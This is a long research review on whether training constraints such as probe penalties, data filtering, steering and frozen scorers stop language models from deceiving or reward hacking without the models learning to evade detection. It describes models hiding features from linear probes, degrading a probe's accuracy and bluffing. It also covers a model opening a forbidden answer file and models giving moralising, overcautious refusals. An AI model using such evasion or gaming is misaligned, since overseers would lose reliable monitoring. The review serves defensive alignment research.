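Developers use reinforcement learning because exploration helps models find better answers. Cundy and Gleave cite comparisons in which methods that sample from the model being trained consistently outperform methods that use fixed data. Their experiment can't measure how much usefulness is lost by limiting exploration, because the dataset doesn't score how useful an honest answer is. They also doubt that a strong KL penalty is practical for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models have been steadily weakening the penalty.

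How much improvement a developer gives up by limiting the search depends on whether the improvement is easier to find than the escape. Suppose a useful new skill appears in one answer in 1,000 and an escape in one in a million. Sampling 10,000 answers would produce about ten examples of the skill, with only a 1% chance of an escape. If the skill were as rare as the escape, any sample large enough to probably include the skill would probably include an escape too. Limiting the search is therefore much better suited to refining what a model already does fairly often, such as answering honestly, than to teaching it to solve problems it almost never solves.

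A possible compromise is to use the detector only to label fixed pairs and let the model explore freely on tasks where a program can check the answer. Cundy and Gleave didn't test this, and the later exploration could bring the deception back.

### Removing the knowledge before training

Kennedy and Read's point about timing suggests acting before the model has learned the behaviour. The simplest way is to remove the relevant text from the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns to predict words. Filtering is meant to stop the representation from forming. It isn't a constraint on internal representations in the sense used so far, because training has no probe score to lower.

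In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and about 9% in a shorter final stage. The filtered models did much worse on multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology, which stood in for dangerous knowledge, with no observed loss in unrelated subjects.

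The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining, such as Circuit Breakers. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers, much as in the experiment with image classifiers, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

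O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is little training in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and its 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the model was originally trained on. They think collecting good data would be the harder part for an attacker. The result also depends on how the attacker trains. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate, and the filtered model that Rosati and colleagues tested lost its resistance much sooner when the learning rate was large.

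Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents lowered performance only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, and the token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology but no worse in more distant subjects.

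Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text each large model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the activations for unwanted text. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much, far less than the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found with document filtering. The two studies used different subjects, safeguards and measures of recovery, so it is hard to tell which figure is more typical. As models grew, the retraining needed fell as a share of the original training for both filtered and unlearned models, but it fell faster after RMU.

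Filtering may work less well if a model can infer the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Evo 2, a DNA sequence model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe on Evo 2's hidden layers could predict the effects of viral mutations and how dangerous a virus is about as well as a model trained without filtering. Fine-tuning on the excluded genomes also improved some of these abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) objects that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the improvement doesn't show how much protection the filter gave.

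A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer to each question, the filtered models did well. Adding Circuit Breakers helped, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a passage with the answer.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering the training data may not prevent deception, the main concern here, because deception doesn't depend on rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They cite earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. A model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour before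 later training can teach it to avoid it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a tendency much closer to deception. They asked models with 6.9 billion parameters to choose between two actions in scenarios about lying, seeking power or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the pretraining data reduced this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic stories and articles about AI systems that behave well reduced it to 9%. On questions drawn from sources that the synthetic documents didn't cover, the three rates were 40%, 22% and 6%.

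The benefit didn't depend much on adding this synthetic text early. After the same later training, models that had received it throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that received it only in the last 1% of pretraining. Late insertion used about a tenth as much synthetic text. Average scores on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% with early insertion and to 47% with late insertion. These were single training runs, and choosing between two written options differs greatly from deceiving someone in practice. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that a tendency becomes fixed unless developers act at the start.

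Constraining a model from the start of pretraining can be worse than starting later. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their interventions rewrote harmful text to explain the danger, added examples of refusals and, in some runs, marked harmful passages with a special tag. The researchers introduced the interventions at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never, and used only safe text until then. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% produced the safest models, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before any later training. Starting from the beginning was best only when the researchers used the tags to steer the model away from harmful continuations during generation.

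Starting earlier also meant using more safety data in total, so timing wasn't the only difference between the runs. But more safety data didn't consistently produce safer models. Earlier starts caused no obvious loss of capability, with average test scores of 37.2% when the interventions began immediately and 35.6% when they began after 60% of pretraining.

None of these experiments applied a probe penalty during pretraining. A vaccine can produce antibodies before an infection, but such a penalty would have to wait, because a developer can fit a probe for deception only after the model represents deception in some form. By then the model may already have the means to deceive. Starting the penalty as soon as a probe works would also give gradient descent more time to escape it.

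Early changes to the training data might still help a constraint applied later. Sam and colleagues found that linear probes separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models trained on tagged examples from the beginning. If the same held for deception, a developer could use early training to make lies easier to detect, then use the detector later to label answers. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a higher detection rate was one of the changes that turned deceptive GRPO runs into honest ones.

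## Can a constraint work with the training signal instead of against it?

The designs so far try to make escape harder by adding detectors, increasing the distance or limiting the search. A developer can also make it easier for the model to give up the behaviour. In the third prediction, escape became rarer as its cost c rose above d, the cost of giving up the behaviour. Lowering d should therefore help as much as raising c.

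Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, bases its approach to training on this idea. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes the principle as not fighting gradient descent. Some interpretability researchers outside the company make similar arguments. A constraint has to withstand everything that training can find if breaking it is the only way to do well on the training data. If the data also allow an acceptable solution, the constraint only has to be harder to break than that solution is to learn.

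Critics reply that nobody can interpret everything that changes during training. If a developer blocks the changes that a tool can interpret, the model may learn the same behaviour through changes that nobody understands and the tool misses. They would therefore rather keep such tools for testing finished models. Goodfire accepts that simple versions of training against a probe fail in this way, but argues that better versions have worked so far. It is a start-up with outside investors, and its own researchers produced much of the evidence for its approach, so results from other groups would be especially useful.

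Some experimental treatments for infections block the toxin that makes the patient ill, or the chemical signals that bacteria use to coordinate an attack, instead of killing the bacteria. These drugs leave susceptible bacteria alive to compete with resistant ones, so resistance should bring a smaller advantage. But toxins often help the bacteria that make them. If a toxin releases nutrients or helps the bacteria reach another patient, strains that keep it working despite the drug will still spread. The strength of selection for resistance therefore depends on how much the blocked trait helped the bacteria. Similarly, the pressure to escape a training constraint depends on how much of the loss can be removed only through the unwanted behaviour.

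### Blocking a single direction

Goodfire gives an example of a constraint that fights gradient descent. A model trains on texts that solve arithmetic problems in the speech of a pirate, and the developer wants it to learn only the arithmetic. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, helps find the direction v that represents pirate speech. The developer then removes this direction from every gradient g:

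g′ = g − (g·v)·v, where v has length 1

The update no longer pushes the activations along v. But the training text is still full of pirate speech, so producing it still lowers the loss. Goodfire says the method eventually fails because the model learns a new way to express the concept.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analysed a close relative of this method, which removes the direction from the activations themselves. They work at Goodfire too. In their simplest model, an input x contains some useful features and one unwanted feature, x_u. The first layer computes Wx, a fixed projection P removes the direction that encodes x_u, and the output is w·PWx. The column W_u of the first layer determines how x_u enters the activations. Under gradient descent it changes as

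dW_u/dt = −(Pw) · E[ δ·x_u ]

where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For squared error, δ is simply the output minus the correct answer.

The vector Pw lies outside the direction that P removes, so the unwanted feature grows back where the projection doesn't act. How fast it grows depends on E[δ·x_u], which measures how strongly the model's remaining errors are related to that feature. Immediately after the projection begins, this equals −β, where β is the weight that the best linear prediction gives to x_u, so a more useful feature returns sooner.

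The formula also suggests that a fixed projection might hold if the other features predict the correct answer as well as the unwanted one does. As the model learns to use those features, the errors that drive the escape shrink, so E[δ·x_u] approaches zero and the unwanted feature stops growing back.

### When the data allow two solutions

Fel and colleagues tested this kind of case with 2,066 photographs of birds. Every land bird appeared in front of land and every water bird in front of water, so a network could classify the training photographs perfectly using either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, the network correctly classified only 51.6% of photographs in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

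They then added a penalty in the loss that left the network free to represent the background but not to use it. If s(z) is the network's score for a class when its activations are z, and v is the direction that represents the background, one version of the penalty is

(∇s(z)·v)²

The penalty is zero when a small change in the background leaves the score unchanged. A network can satisfy it by classifying the bird itself, without losing accuracy on the training photographs. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version of the penalty. Some versions left the background easy to detect with the original direction, while others removed it from the representation.

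The network could still escape the penalty even though an acceptable solution existed. When Fel and colleagues kept v fixed, the network moved its representation of the background to a new direction, where the penalty had no effect. When they re-estimated v every 50 steps, the penalty kept up with this movement, and accuracy in the worst combination rose from about 85% to 95%. Backgrounds may be quicker to learn than birds, in which case the network uses them before it has learned the better solution.

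Re-estimating a direction frequently can also lead a network to encode the feature nonlinearly, so that a linear probe misses it. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed whatever direction currently encoded an unwanted feature. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the feature returned in a form that a linear probe could read. When they did it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4% of the feature's variation, but a nonlinear probe could explain 99%. The network's accuracy was 80%, and the best possible accuracy without the feature was 65%, so the network was still using the feature.

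The unwanted feature, x_u, had survived as a product with another feature. Suppose x_u is either 1 or −1, and one activation holds a useful feature a while another holds a·x_u. When a is as often positive as negative, both activations average zero whatever the value of x_u, so no linear probe can find a difference. But the two activations have the same sign when x_u is 1 and opposite signs when it is −1, which a nonlinear probe can detect. Goodfire's critics fear this kind of escape, although this example comes from one run of a very small network in which nothing else could replace the unwanted feature.

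Fel and colleagues also tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen language model on a task where it could earn full reward honestly or dishonestly. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target, and a separate file gave the target itself, but the model had instructions not to open that file. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model that learned this did not need the file.

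Under ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method from the lie-detector experiment, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Fel and colleagues then subtracted from the reward a probe's score for how strongly the activations indicated a forbidden action. The model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and it solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly by the end of training. Throwing out the attempts that opened the file, without a probe, worked in only one of three runs.

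One experiment compared three ways of computing the score: from the model in training with no gradient, from the model in training with gradients flowing through the probe, and from a separate frozen model that read the same text. All three suppressed the behaviour. But when gradients flowed through the probe, its accuracy on examples from the starting model fell from 98% to 57% after 150 updates, where guessing gives 50%. With the other two methods, it stayed between 87% and 90%. A refitted probe reached at least 97% in every case.

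The easy honest solution was therefore enough to remove the behaviour, but it didn't protect the probe. Gradients through the probe push the model toward any change that lowers the probe's score, even when the behaviour is disappearing anyway. The good behaviour also carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, which came with a forbidden file of answers. The starting model opened that file in 30% of puzzles, compared with at most 0.4% after training with the penalty and 99% after ordinary training on the number problems.

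### Supplying the trait from outside

Preventative steering aims to keep a model from learning a bad trait, such as sycophancy, without using a penalty. A developer who expects the training data to teach the trait first finds a direction in the activations that represents it. During training, the developer adds this direction to the activations, so the model already behaves as the data would train it to and the weights need to change less. The developer stops adding the direction when training ends.

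A simplified calculation shows how this differs from a penalty. Suppose that the training data call for an amount a of the trait, the weights supply m and steering supplies k. With squared error, the loss is

½·(m + k − a)²

and is lowest when m = a − k. Once the steering stops, the model expresses only a − k of the trait. With a penalty of weight λ on the trait instead, the loss is

½·(m − a)² + ½·λ·m²

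and is lowest when m = a/(1 + λ). If a is 1, steering with k = 0.9 and a penalty with λ = 9 both leave m at 0.1. But with steering the error has fallen to zero, while with the penalty the model still falls 0.9 short of what the data call for. Any way of expressing the trait that the penalty misses would reduce this error, so the gradient continues to favour escape.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was learning 1,000 new facts. Ordinary training raised the model's accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but increased hallucination, meaning confident statements that are false or made up. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its earlier level and kept accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the direction after training, each time the model answered, reduced hallucination just as much,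 but accuracy dropped to 37%.

They then applied preventative steering while training on medical text that didn't teach the traits. Scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero, as expected from the calculation, because the weights learn to offset whatever steering adds. Performance on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

Other results are less favourable. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination, and increased the steering strength in steps. Without steering, the models scored between 89% and 100% on the trait they were taught. The table gives their scores at the strongest setting, and how often attempts to get harmful answers from the models trained on hallucination data succeeded.

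| Model | Sycophancy with steering | Hallucination with steering | Successful attacks, without and with hallucination steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0%, 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3%, 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2%, 6.3% |

Steering suppressed the traits only partly, and hallucination steering changed the models' refusals much more than it changed hallucination. This was mostly welcome, since training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals. But sycophancy steering on the Llama model raised the share of attacks that succeeded from 8.2% to 11.9%. General knowledge and coherence stayed nearly constant, so a developer who measured only those would have missed both changes. Tang and colleagues steered a single layer while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may partly explain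 why they suppressed the traits to different degrees. Each of Tang and colleagues' results comes from one run.

Unlike filtering, steering doesn't require anyone to find the examples that teach the trait. Fel and colleagues studied a stage of preference training that made the OLMo 3 model more sycophantic, although a judge model found sycophancy in less than 1% of the training answers. Removing suspicious examples or penalising individual answers reduced sycophancy little more than slower learning would have. Preventative steering did better, and a penalty on how much the model's preferences depended on the sycophancy direction did best. The penalty kept sycophancy near its earlier level, while the model gained nearly all the usual improvement on other tests. Afterwards, the AUC of the original direction had fallen only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted probe still separated the examples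 perfectly.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning also dates from 2025. A person looks through a model's internal features for those linked to an unwanted trait, and the training program removes their directions from the activations on every example. After training, the developer stops removing these directions and uses the model normally.

The method resembles the fixed projection that failed in Fel and colleagues' analysis, so its success depends on what else the model can learn. Its best-known use is against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Such a model can fit the data by becoming generally malicious or by learning only to write insecure code. If training removes the directions for malice, the model can still fit the data with the narrower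 solution, which leaves few errors that becoming malicious would correct. The restriction lacks this protection when the model can fit the data only by learning the removed concept, as in the pirate example.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models tested, which had 24 and 32 billion parameters. The method required a new sparse autoencoder for each model, and people had to interpret the features. Emergent misalignment is less consistent in models of this size than in larger ones, so the figure may not carry over.

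A simpler related method, inoculation prompting, supplies the trait through text. Developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this one instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment in several settings while the models still learned the narrow task. In one test with GPT-4.1 mini, the misalignment rate fell from about 20% to about 3%.

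But the model may learn to misbehave only when something in its context resembles the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies for emergent misalignment, including inoculation prompting, can hide the behaviour until a particular context triggers it. Adding written reasoning to the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The study did not test preventative steering, which could have a similar weakness if a later input moves the activations in the direction that steering supplied during training.

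### Paying a model to correct itself

Goodfire's most detailed example gives the model an explicit way to do the right thing. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to deal with its own hallucinations. They began with long answers to about 20,000 factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out the claims in these answers and checked them on the web. The team then used the results to fit probes to Gemma's activations.

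The system works in four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each one is to be false.
2. When a claim looks doubtful, the model receives it again in a separate exchange. The model can keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it, and writes a short text to match.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model reads that text. A probe on the copy's activations scores whether a withdrawal or correction resolves the problem. Separate ratings of whether the text is clear and on topic multiply the score.
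4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more probable.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It wrote 32 candidate texts for each doubtful claim and used the probes to choose the best. The reduction has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
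- 13 points came from the corrections themselves.

Without the inserted corrections, training reduced errors by 31%, and only this part of the reduction is a change in how the model behaves unassisted. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections, so a little over half of the full reduction was available without any reinforcement learning. Inserting corrections also made the model slightly more cautious, lowering the average number of claims per answer from 63.6 to 59.1. Without them, training hardly changed the number of claims, so the model hadn't reduced its errors just by saying less.

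The probes still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues found that the reward probes chose among the 32 candidates as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's, though they compared only one training run. The monitoring probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations when corrections were inserted, and 85% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations. It is less surprising that the monitoring probes still worked, because training never rewarded the model for evading them.

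Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe, which fits Goodfire's principle. The model could always withdraw a claim, so it never needed to produce the right answer. But the frozen copy also blocked the easiest way to evade the probe, which is to change the activations without changing the text. The main results don't include a run without the option to withdraw, so we can't tell how much each feature of the design contributed. Prasad and colleagues also warn that the model might still learn to evade the probe with further training.

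### Where a frozen scorer falls short

Freezing a scorer doesn't correct its mistakes. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested a frozen reward model with small agents in four grid-based games and three simulated robot tasks. They trained the reward model on examples without any cheating, froze it, and then trained each agent on the model's predictions instead of the actual rewards, which a cheating agent could inflate.

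In five of the seven tasks, these agents did as well as agents trained on the true objective. One of the failures was in a game that penalized a shortcut only when a supervisor was present. The supervisor was always there in the examples used to fit the reward model, but only half the time in the full game. Nine of the ten agents in that game did worse than the worst agent trained on the true objective. In one of the successful tasks, which involved a robot, a single agent found errors in the frozen model, and its predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed. Opryshko and colleagues conclude that a frozen reward model is enough where it already captures the true reward. These agents are much simpler than language models, but a probe on a frozen copy has the same limitation.

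Fel and colleagues found something similar in language models. They trained Mistral-7B and a Llama model that no longer refused harmful requests, using a reward based on the harmfulness score each answer got from a frozen copy of the model. Average harmfulness on a 0-to-1 scale fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 in both models, while the original probe's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.84 or 0.85. When gradients instead flowed through continually refitted probes, harmfulness fell to 0.16 and 0.19, and the original probe's AUC dropped to 0.64 and 0.52.

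The frozen copy preserved the probe better but made the models too cautious. They refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests, compared with 2% to 10% when gradients flowed through the probes. With longer training, they produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless. The scorer measured harm but not helpfulness, so models could score well without giving good answers. An acceptable alternative has to be rewarded too, as the honest solutions were in the number problems.

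### How much should honesty pay?

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a condition under which training favours the acceptable alternative. The paper is about rewards and includes no constraint on internal representations, but the same calculation matters whenever a developer wants honesty to be the easier option.

In one of their tasks, a model has to judge whether a short computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. No test can fully confirm the answer "correct", so that answer always receives a fixed reward b. A confirmed bug receives r, and a failed attempt receives nothing. On a buggy program, the model can therefore bluff by answering "correct" and be certain of receiving b.

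Suppose a model's attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed with probability p. If a bluff gets reward b and a valid honest answer gets reward r, an honest attempt gets p·r on average, so GRPO should favor honesty over bluffing when p·r/b is greater than 1. In the main logic task, where proofs took two steps, p was 0.77 before training, so the reward for a valid honest answer had to be at least 1.3 times the reward for a bluff.

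This leaves out the programs that really are correct. Rewarding "correct" on those programs makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones too. With this effect included, a training step makes the model more honest when

p̃·r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o·c) / (W_t·b)

The symbols have these meanings:

- p̃ is the success rate of honest attempts, averaged with most weight on the problems where the model is still undecided between the two verdicts.
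- W_t measures how undecided the model is on buggy programs. It is the sum of h(1 − h) over them, where h is the probability of answering "buggy".
- W_o is the same sum for correct programs.
- c is how much more the right answer earns than the wrong one, on average, on correct programs.
- s measures how strongly learning about correct programs changes the verdict on buggy ones, relative to learning about buggy ones.

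κ is 1 if the model is equally undecided on both kinds of program, s is 1, and c equals b. An honest attempt must then earn twice as much on average as a bluff before honesty starts to rise. Bottman and Oblomkov measured values close to this in two code models.

The success rate can also improve during training, because the checker rewards only valid attempts. To isolate this effect, the paper compares the checker with a lottery that gives reward r at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs on the logic tasks with p·r/b below 1, all nine lottery runs ended almost entirely in bluffing, while five of the nine checker runs ended with at least 60% honest answers. The paper's title refers to the race seen in all four checker runs with p·r/b at 0.95,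 where honesty fell at first but the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86 in time for honesty to recover.

Just above the threshold, honesty dips before it rises. At the start, the model's answers to the other kind of problem are still unsettled, so κ is large. As those answers settle, κ shrinks. In the main logic task, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered. In the code tasks, it fell nearly to zero before recovering. A developer who stopped the run during the dip would wrongly conclude that the reward had failed.

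Removing the correct programs from the code training prevented the dip in the one run where this was tested, but the model then called every program buggy. Rewarding honesty too strongly has a similar effect, because the push towards answering "buggy" spreads to correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would begin when p·r/b reached about 2.2. The two code models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs at a ratio of 2, but only 45% and 52% at a ratio of 3.

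These results suggest training with a high reward for checked honest answers until the success rate improves, then cutting the reward to the intended level. On a harder version of the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only answers with valid proofs, then switched to a reward that would have put the original model at p·r/b = 0.92. Honesty stayed above 67% in all three runs and ended around 80%. In models trained with the second reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%.

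Whether a mild start helps depends on what the conditions favour during that time. A slow rise in drug dose let bacteria acquire resistance to two drugs in steps, because the low doses favoured partly resistant cells. The generous phase, however, favoured honest attempts and made them more successful. A constraint that starts weakly and leaves the bad behaviour highly rewarded would be closer to the slow rise in dose.

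The models that ended up bluffing still represented the truth. A linear probe fitted before training separated true from false cases in ten such models with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. But at its original threshold, it accepted most of the false cases as true. Training used no probe, so ordinary rewards can make a probe with a fixed threshold unreliable even when there is no constraint to escape.

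The comparison of rewards also applies to Cundy and Gleave's lie detector. They set the reward at 2 for an undetected lie, −1 for a detected lie and 1 for a truthful answer. If a truthful answer is instead worth T, lying has a higher expected reward only when the detector catches less than (2 − T)/3 of the model's lies. Raising T from 1 to 1.5 would lower this threshold from one third to one sixth. A lie that the detector never caught would still get a higher reward than a truthful answer until T reached 2.

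## What evidence would show that a constraint raises the cost of escape?

Many results on training constraints come from a single run per setting, but a constraint that holds in one run may fail in the next. Biologists have a similar problem, because bacterial cultures that start out alike can end up with very different numbers of resistant cells. Their tests for resistance account for this variation, and much of the method also applies to training.

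### Jackpots in identical cultures

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, a few resistant cells often survive and regrow. In the early 1940s, biologists disagreed about whether contact with the virus made these cells resistant or they had mutated beforehand. *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbruck, 1943) answered the question by comparing many small cultures grown separately.

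If contact with the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving. Similar cultures should then contain similar numbers of resistant cells, with a variance roughly equal to the mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the numbers should vary far more, because a mutation leaves more resistant descendants the earlier it occurs. Luria and Delbruck compared this second case to a slot machine that usually pays little but occasionally hits the jackpot.

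In one experiment, Luria and Delbrück grew 87 cultures of *E. coli* and spread each whole culture on a plate with a virus. The cultures averaged 28.6 resistant bacteria, with a variance of 6,431. Twenty-nine cultures contained none, and four contained more than 200. In another test, ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15, so the plating didn't cause the large differences between cultures.

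The empty cultures also reveal the mutation rate. If a culture undergoes m mutations on average, the chance that it undergoes none is

p₀ = e^(−m)

Here p₀ is 29/87, or one third, so m is about 1.1. With 240 million bacteria per culture, this comes to roughly three mutations per billion cell divisions. When Luria and Delbruck estimated the rate from the average number of resistant bacteria instead, they got a figure about five times as high, because a few early mutations inflated the average.

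Training runs with different random seeds correspond to separate cultures. A thousand answers from one finished model are like samples from a single culture, so they measure that model precisely but are weak evidence about what the next run will do. Averages across runs can also mislead. If one run in 20 ends with escapes in 90% of answers and the others end with none, the average is 4.5%, a rate that no run had. Cundy and Gleave's reinforcement learning runs had this kind of split, ending either mostly honest or overwhelmingly deceptive. A developer should therefore count how many runs escaped as well as how many answers did.

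The spread of escape times across runs may also show how training escapes. If a run has a constant chance r of finding an escape at each step, the share of runs that have not escaped after t steps is e^(−rt), and the mean and standard deviation of the escape time are both 1/r. If training must make k such discoveries in sequence, the standard deviation falls to 1/√k of the mean, or 58% when k is three. If a gradient leads every run along much the same path, the runs should escape at about the same time. A narrow spread is only a clue, since a long delay between finding an escape and its spread through the model's answers would also make the times more alike.

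### What a short test misses

A drug can kill bacteria well in a short test and still lose its effect once they evolve, so killing and resistance need separate tests. *Resistance-resistant antibacterial treatment strategies* (2023) reports that many studies of antibiotic combinations measure killing but few measure how the combination affects resistance. An experiment on a training constraint has the same gap if it measures only how far the unwanted behaviour fell.

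Maharramov (2026), in *Integrating rational design principles to develop resistance-limiting antibiotics for Gram-negative pathogens*, used two tests of resistance on 16 antibiotics, several still in development, and eight bacterial strains. The short test put about 10 billion cells on plates containing the drug and counted the colonies that appeared within two days. The long test was serial passage. For each combination of drug and strain, ten populations started at a dose that roughly halved their growth. Every three days, the survivors went into fresh wells containing 0.5 to 2.5 times the previous dose. After 20 transfers, or about 60 days, there were 728 evolved populations.

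The two tests can give very different results for the same drug. In the two-day test, three of the strains produced no mutants resistant to polymyxin B, an antibiotic that attacks the bacterial membrane. In the longer test, which used serial passage, some populations could withstand more than 1,024 times the original dose, although these weren't necessarily from the same three strains. Maharramov points out that a short test can't detect very rare mutations or combinations of mutations. Serial passage can detect them because it gives resistance time to build up in stages. Training against a constraint for a few hundred steps is more like the two-day test.

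Serial passage also needs a comparison drug to which bacteria are known to evolve resistance. *Broad-Spectrum Antimicrobial Activity of a Ruthenium(II) Polypyridyl Complex against Multidrug-Resistant Uropathogens* describes a 42-day test with five populations per drug. Resistance to the new compound didn't increase significantly, but resistance to ciprofloxacin rose about 1,024-fold and resistance to nitrofurantoin about 32-fold. These increases show that the bacteria had enough time and variation to evolve resistance. A test of a training constraint could include a weak constraint for the same purpose. If training doesn't escape the weak constraint either, the result gives no evidence about the strong one. The loss penalty in the toxicity experiment had this problem, because training never escaped even a single probe.

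A test that finds no resistance sets only an upper limit on how often resistance arises. Standard tests of the drug nitroxoline produced no resistant colonies. *Nitroxoline resistance is associated with significant fitness loss* correctly reports this as a frequency below about one in 10 billion rather than zero, since resistant strains do exist.

### Early signs of escape

Noticing an escape while it is still developing would help. *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* (Kennedy and Read, 2020) suggests three ways to do this for vaccines, using samples that most trials already collect. Blood samples can show how many separate parts of the virus a person's immune system attacks. Nasal swabs can show how much virus vaccinated people carry, and intermediate amounts are a warning because the virus can still vary and spread. Researchers can also sequence the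 virus from people who fell ill and compare the vaccinated group with the control group. If the sequences differ, the vaccine is probably selecting for variants that resist it. A malaria vaccine trial in Papua New Guinea found this kind of selection.

A developer can make a similar comparison to the sequence comparison by training a second model on the same data without the constraint, collecting confirmed violations from both models, and checking what share of each model's violations the training probe misses. A higher share in the constrained model could be an early sign of escape. But the share also rises when training removes the violations that the probe detects and leaves the rest, so the developer also needs the number of undetected violations.

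For example, suppose the unconstrained model commits 100 violations in 1,000 answers and the probe misses 10 of them. If the constrained model commits 15 and the probe misses 12, the share missed has risen from 10% to 80%, but the number missed has barely changed, so training has mostly removed violations the probe could detect. If the constrained model instead commits 80 violations and the probe misses 70, undetected violations have become seven times as common, and training must have produced new ones.

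### What to measure in a model

These comparisons all depend on knowing which answers are violations, and the constraint's own probe can't be used to determine that. The safest tests use tasks where the truth is recorded. In Fel and colleagues' number problems, a program could check whether the model had opened the forbidden file, and in Cundy and Gleave's dataset, each prompt included the facts that a lie would contradict.

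When a judge model decides, its mistakes matter most after the behaviour has become rare. If the judge catches a share s of violations and wrongly flags a share f of acceptable answers, and v is the true violation rate, it will flag

s·v + f·(1 − v)

of all answers. Solving for v gives

v = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

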